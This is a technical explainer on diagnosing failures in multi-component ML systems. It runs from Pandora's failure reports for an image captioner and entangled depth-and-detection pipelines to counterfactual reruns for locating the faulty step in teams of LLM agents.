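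An improvement defeats itself when it raises one of these by more than it lowers the others.

Wu and colleagues found a case where improving one model made others worse, in a system like those in self-driving cars. The first model compares the pictures from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, which gives its distance. Other models use the result to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained the first model toward a different objective, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But after they retrained the car detector, its average precision (on a scale from 0 to 100) fell from 39.91 to 38.75. A second type of detector also got worse, from 33.64 to 32.78.

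Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in car detection to upstream error, because the new depth model was more accurate for near points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars are fairly far away. With perfect depth information, the first detector's precision would have been 68.06. A component fix like those Nushi used would therefore have made depth estimation look well worth improving, yet this real improvement to it made car detection worse.

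The pedestrian results illustrate the other two kinds of error. With the new depth model, one detector's precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64 even after retraining on the same examples, although Wu and colleagues tested it only on pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new depth model was better. The detector's training data had included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

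The loss in car detection is only about one point, and Wu and colleagues do not give a margin of error for it. It also depends on how one scores the depth model. *On the Metrics for Evaluating Monocular Depth Estimation* (Gurram and López, 2023) reports tests of eight models that estimate depth from a single picture, with three types of car detector retrained on the output of each. The usual depth scores ranked the models in roughly the same order as the detection results. Error relative to an object's true distance was the best guide to detection performance. Gurram and López left open whether a given gain in depth accuracy predicts a gain in detection, and recommended that developers also test detection until that is known.

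## Pandora and later work on describing and testing failures

When a crowd worker deletes a false word from the Visual Detector's list, the deletion improves the list and also records what was wrong with it. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, used such records to build Pandora, a set of tools for describing failures, and tried it on the same captioning system. They turned the 2017 corrections into measures of how good each component's original output had been:

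- For the Visual Detector, they compared each word list before and after correction, which gave its precision and recall on that photograph.
- For the Language Model, they worked out how many of its sentences workers had marked as implausible or not fluent.
- For the Caption Reranker, they noted whether workers had picked the system's caption from the top ten, and whether workers had found any good caption there.

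### Describing a failure and testing a repair

A fix workflow changes a component's output and shows how this affects the caption. Pandora finds conditions associated with unsatisfactory captions without changing anything, so it cannot by itself show what a repair would achieve.

Take the condition "the word list contains no false words". In the notation of causal inference, Pandora estimates

P(unsatisfactory | no false words)

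which is the share of bad captions among photographs whose lists were already clean. A designer deciding whether to improve the detector needs

P(unsatisfactory | do(no false words))

which is the share of bad captions after somebody has cleaned every list. Photographs with clean lists are probably simple scenes, which the Language Model and the Caption Reranker also handle well. A cluttered photograph may still get a bad caption once its list is clean, so the first figure would make a better detector look more valuable than it is.

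At the end of the 2017 paper, Nushi and colleagues hoped for models that predict which fix is most likely to help on a given input, so that a running system could ask people for that fix. Pandora instead predicts failures, which could help a system decide when to ask for help, but not what help to ask for. The ratings from the 2017 experiment were suitable data for the more ambitious task of predicting fixes.

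### How Pandora builds its reports

1. Pandora groups the photographs by topic. It represents each one by its list of objects and repeatedly merges the most similar groups, a method called agglomerative hierarchical clustering. The designer can merge groups further, for example snowboarding with skiing. The 1,000 test photographs formed 30 groups.
2. For each group, it trains a small decision tree, which predicts from a few yes-or-no questions whether people will find the caption satisfactory. The designer can open any branch and look at the photographs in it.
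3. It ranks the features by how much each one reveals about satisfaction. A tree tends to leave out a feature that overlaps with one it has already used, so the ranking can show conditions that the tree omits.

The ranking uses mutual information. For a feature X and the outcome Y (satisfactory or not), this is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

summed over all combinations of values. It is zero when knowing the feature says nothing about the outcome.

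Each summary of this kind is a performance view. There are four views because the designer can describe either the content of the photographs or the state of the components, using data from either people or the system.

| | Crowd data | System data |
|---|---|---|
| Content: when does it fail? | Objects and activities that workers thought the caption should mention | Objects and activities that the detector reported |
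| Component: how does it fail? | Quality of each component's output, from the corrections | Each component's own confidence scores |

Crowd data describe what is really in the picture, which helps a designer tell users when to expect mistakes. System data are available for every new photograph without human work, so a running system could use them to warn of a likely failure.

### What the views showed

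In the groups built from crowd data, 80% of baseball photographs had a satisfactory caption, compared with 58.6% of kitchen photographs. With 30 groups, the average group has about 33 photographs. For two groups of that size, the margin of error on this difference is about 22 points, as large as the difference.

The gap is larger between two groups of animal photographs in the system data. Captions were satisfactory for 80% of the photographs in the group where the detector mostly reported giraffes and zebras, but for only 32.1% in the group where it mostly reported dogs, cats, people and bears. One likely reason is that the detector reported a cat in 20% of all photographs, when only 3.8% had one, so at least four out of five of its cat detections were wrong. "Cat" was also one of the features most informative about failure.

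The next table shows how often the trees correctly predicted whether a caption was satisfactory, using photographs held back from training.

| View | One tree for all photographs | One tree per group |
|---|---|---|
| Content, crowd data | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Component, crowd data | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Content, system data | 62.8% | 78.6% |
| Component, system data | 67.8% | 78.0% |

Always guessing "satisfactory" would be right 57.8% of the time, so a single tree built on crowd-data content was almost useless. The trees for separate groups did much better, but partly because of the grouping itself. For the ten crowd-data groups whose figures Nushi and colleagues report, guessing the more common outcome in each group would be right 71.1% of the time on average. The content trees were right 81.4% of the time, about ten points better. For comparison, an individual worker agreed with the majority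 about 84% of the time.

Using a single tree for all images weakened failure prediction less with component features than with content features. This makes sense because a word such as "standing" may matter in a kitchen but not on a tennis court, while low confidence in the detected words suggests failure almost anywhere. In one general tree, failure was more likely when the detector's confidence in the words of the final caption was 0.92 or lower.

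Only some of the conditions suggest a repair. In the baseball group built from system data, captions were usually wrong when the detector also reported a kite, so deleting the kite is an obvious repair to test. In the kitchen group, captions often failed when someone was standing, and inspection showed that people preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. Deleting "standing" would not give the Language Model that more specific activity.

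The component rankings partly agree with the 2017 experiment. Object precision came second in the crowd-data ranking, and removing false words had helped a lot in the experiment. But object recall came fourth, although adding missing words had helped very little. Photographs with missing words may be difficult for other reasons, or the Language Model may not have been able to use the added words. The ranking has no scores, so recall may also have been only weakly informative. The top feature, whether workers liked the captions in the top ten, nearly restates the outcome, because the final caption is one of those ten.

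### Updates and single models

Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz next helped study what happens when developers really do replace a component. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, cite the 2017 paper on entangled components and Pandora on reporting performance for separate parts of the data. They propose two scores for an update:

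- Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.
- Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made.

An update can introduce errors even without new data. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained a simple credit-risk model on the same data with a different random starting point, it kept only 94.5% of its earlier correct answers on average.

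Their example pipeline reads characters on receipts and passes them to a filter for fake company names such as "Nlke". They trained one character reader on a small clean dataset and a second on five times as much data, in which 25% label noise mixed up "i" with "l" and "o" with "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. Trust compatibility was 89% and error compatibility was 71%, so 29% of the second reader's errors were errors the first had not made. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0, and from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, although nobody had altered the labels for Z.

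The chance of misreading at least one character in a word is

Error(word) = 1 − Accuracy(c₁) × Accuracy(c₂) × … × Accuracy(cₙ)

For "Nlke", the figure rose from 55% to 86.4%. Both numbers are calculated from the accuracy on each character, as Srivastava and colleagues did not run a fraud filter. The reader itself got worse on the characters the filter needed, so this is not a case of non-monotonic error.

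Pandora's trees also led to a product. Microsoft (2021) traces its Error Analysis tool to a research project that began in 2018, and *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021) lists Pandora first among the related research. The tool examines a single model and uses a decision tree or a heat map to find groups of inputs with many errors. In Nushi's example, a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 was wrong for 23.65% of people overall, but for 96.77% of married people with more than 12 years of education and capital gains above 4,401. Like Pandora's content views, the tree uses features of the input. The tool can also change one feature of a person, such as age, and show the new prediction. This is a small test of the model, but it doesn't test a repair to the model.

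### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied the same problem in teams of AI agents. The agents are programs built on large language models. They plan tasks, search the web, read files, write code and send one another text messages. A failed run leaves a long log, and the developer wants to know which step went wrong.

One approach is to have a language model read the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests this on failed runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder half of this benchmark from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and giving the model the human annotators' instructions. They also judged the human answer uncertain in 14 of the 29 cases they checked, often because the agents had attempted the task several times, with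 a separate mistake in each attempt.

Log reading has since improved. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) check each step against a list of constraints before a model decides, and report that their accuracy at finding the critical step is on average 75% better than that of earlier methods. But log reading has the same limit as Pandora. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it, and that a causal claim needs a rerun from the same saved state with only the suspected cause changed.

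*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for such reruns. It saves the state of every agent before each message, so a developer can edit an earlier message and restart the team from that point. Editing a message in this way is close to a component fix, but Epperson and colleagues cite the 2017 paper only for the danger that fixing one component breaks another. They tested the tool on Magentic-One, a team of five agents that Kamar helped develop.

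In the main part of their study, eight people had 30 minutes each to repair a failed run. They made 24 edits, more than half of which added more specific instructions. Only two people got the agents to the right answer. Participants often could not tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents sometimes ignored it and gave different responses from run to run.

Ma and colleagues adapted AGDebugger so that a language model does the editing. They do not cite the 2017 paper, so the connection runs only through AGDebugger. Their system, DoVer, works in four steps:

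1. It splits the log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. A language model names a suspected mistake in each attempt.
3. The model rewrites the plan or the instruction at that point.
4. The agents restart from there with the edited text, three times for each edit.

| Source of the failed tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% |
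| GAIA, mixed difficulty (general assistant tasks) | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics, different agent team) | 198 | 49.0% |

The reruns also test the diagnoses. In the 99 attempts on GAIA tasks of mixed difficulty, they confirmed 16 diagnoses, partly confirmed 5, refuted 21 and left 57 undecided. Many stayed undecided because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. In some of these cases, the web-browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or process PDF files. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the PDF handling, DoVer could solve three tasks that it had previously left undecided.

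The success rates probably overstate what the edits achieved. Ma and colleagues compare the edited runs with the original failure, but agents that failed once may succeed the next time without any edit. This is the same regression to the mean that complicates the captioning results. *MASIF* (2026) describes a fairer test, which restarts the agents from the same point both with the corrected step and with the original one. In four agent configurations, substantially more failed runs succeeded with the correction than with the original step.

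Testing one edit at a time can also miss entanglement. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) simulates a run that fails only if two decisions both go wrong. Each decision goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent makes it again. The run therefore fails 100% of the time if both bad decisions stay in place, 30% if the agent remakes one, and 9% if it remakes both.

Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, which averages how much each step adds across every order in which the steps can be added. Keeping a bad step adds 21 points if it comes first (from 9% to 30%) and 70 points if it comes second (from 30% to 100%), so each step gets 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45, and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. So far, this check covers only simulated runs with known causes. Shah does not cite the 2017 paper, but the calculation assigns blame in a way that allows for entanglement.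 Applying it to the captioning system would also require results from the combinations of repairs that Nushi and colleagues did not run.

### Do the method's two conditions still hold?

The 2017 method needs separable parts and outputs that people can read. Agent teams largely meet both conditions, because the agents are distinct and communicate in text, but reading that text is slow. The logs of the two failed runs in Epperson and colleagues' study contained 6,368 and 7,230 words, and in the first part of the study people spent about ten minutes reading before they edited anything. It also helps to know how the agents work. Some participants gave the web-browsing agent a single instruction to visit several sites, which it was not designed to do. Given the reading time and the knowledge involved, a crowd worker paid five cents could hardly make such corrections well.

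Agents also work in loops, which the 2017 method excludes. A developer can get around this by treating each step of a recorded run as a separate part, but the result then applies only to one step in one run. To decide which agent to improve, the developer would have to combine results from many runs, as Nushi and colleagues did with 1,000 photographs. Some actions also cannot be repeated safely, such as sending an email, which remains sent even after a tool restores the agent's memory.

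A single model that turns a photograph directly into a caption meets neither condition. It has no separate word list for workers to correct, and people cannot read its internal values. It may also lack a readable point at which to draw the new boundaries that Nushi and colleagues suggested. A developer could have the model list the objects, let people correct the list, and then have the model write the caption. But the model would still have the photograph and could ignore the corrections, so the developer would learn little about the value of a better list if the caption did not improve.

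Describing failures is easier to extend to single, less interpretable models than testing fixes is. Nushi and colleagues left such models to future work, but Pandora's content views from crowd data need only a description of each photograph and a rating of its caption. A designer could still learn, for example, that captions fail more often for photographs of kitchens, but would need another way to test what would improve them.
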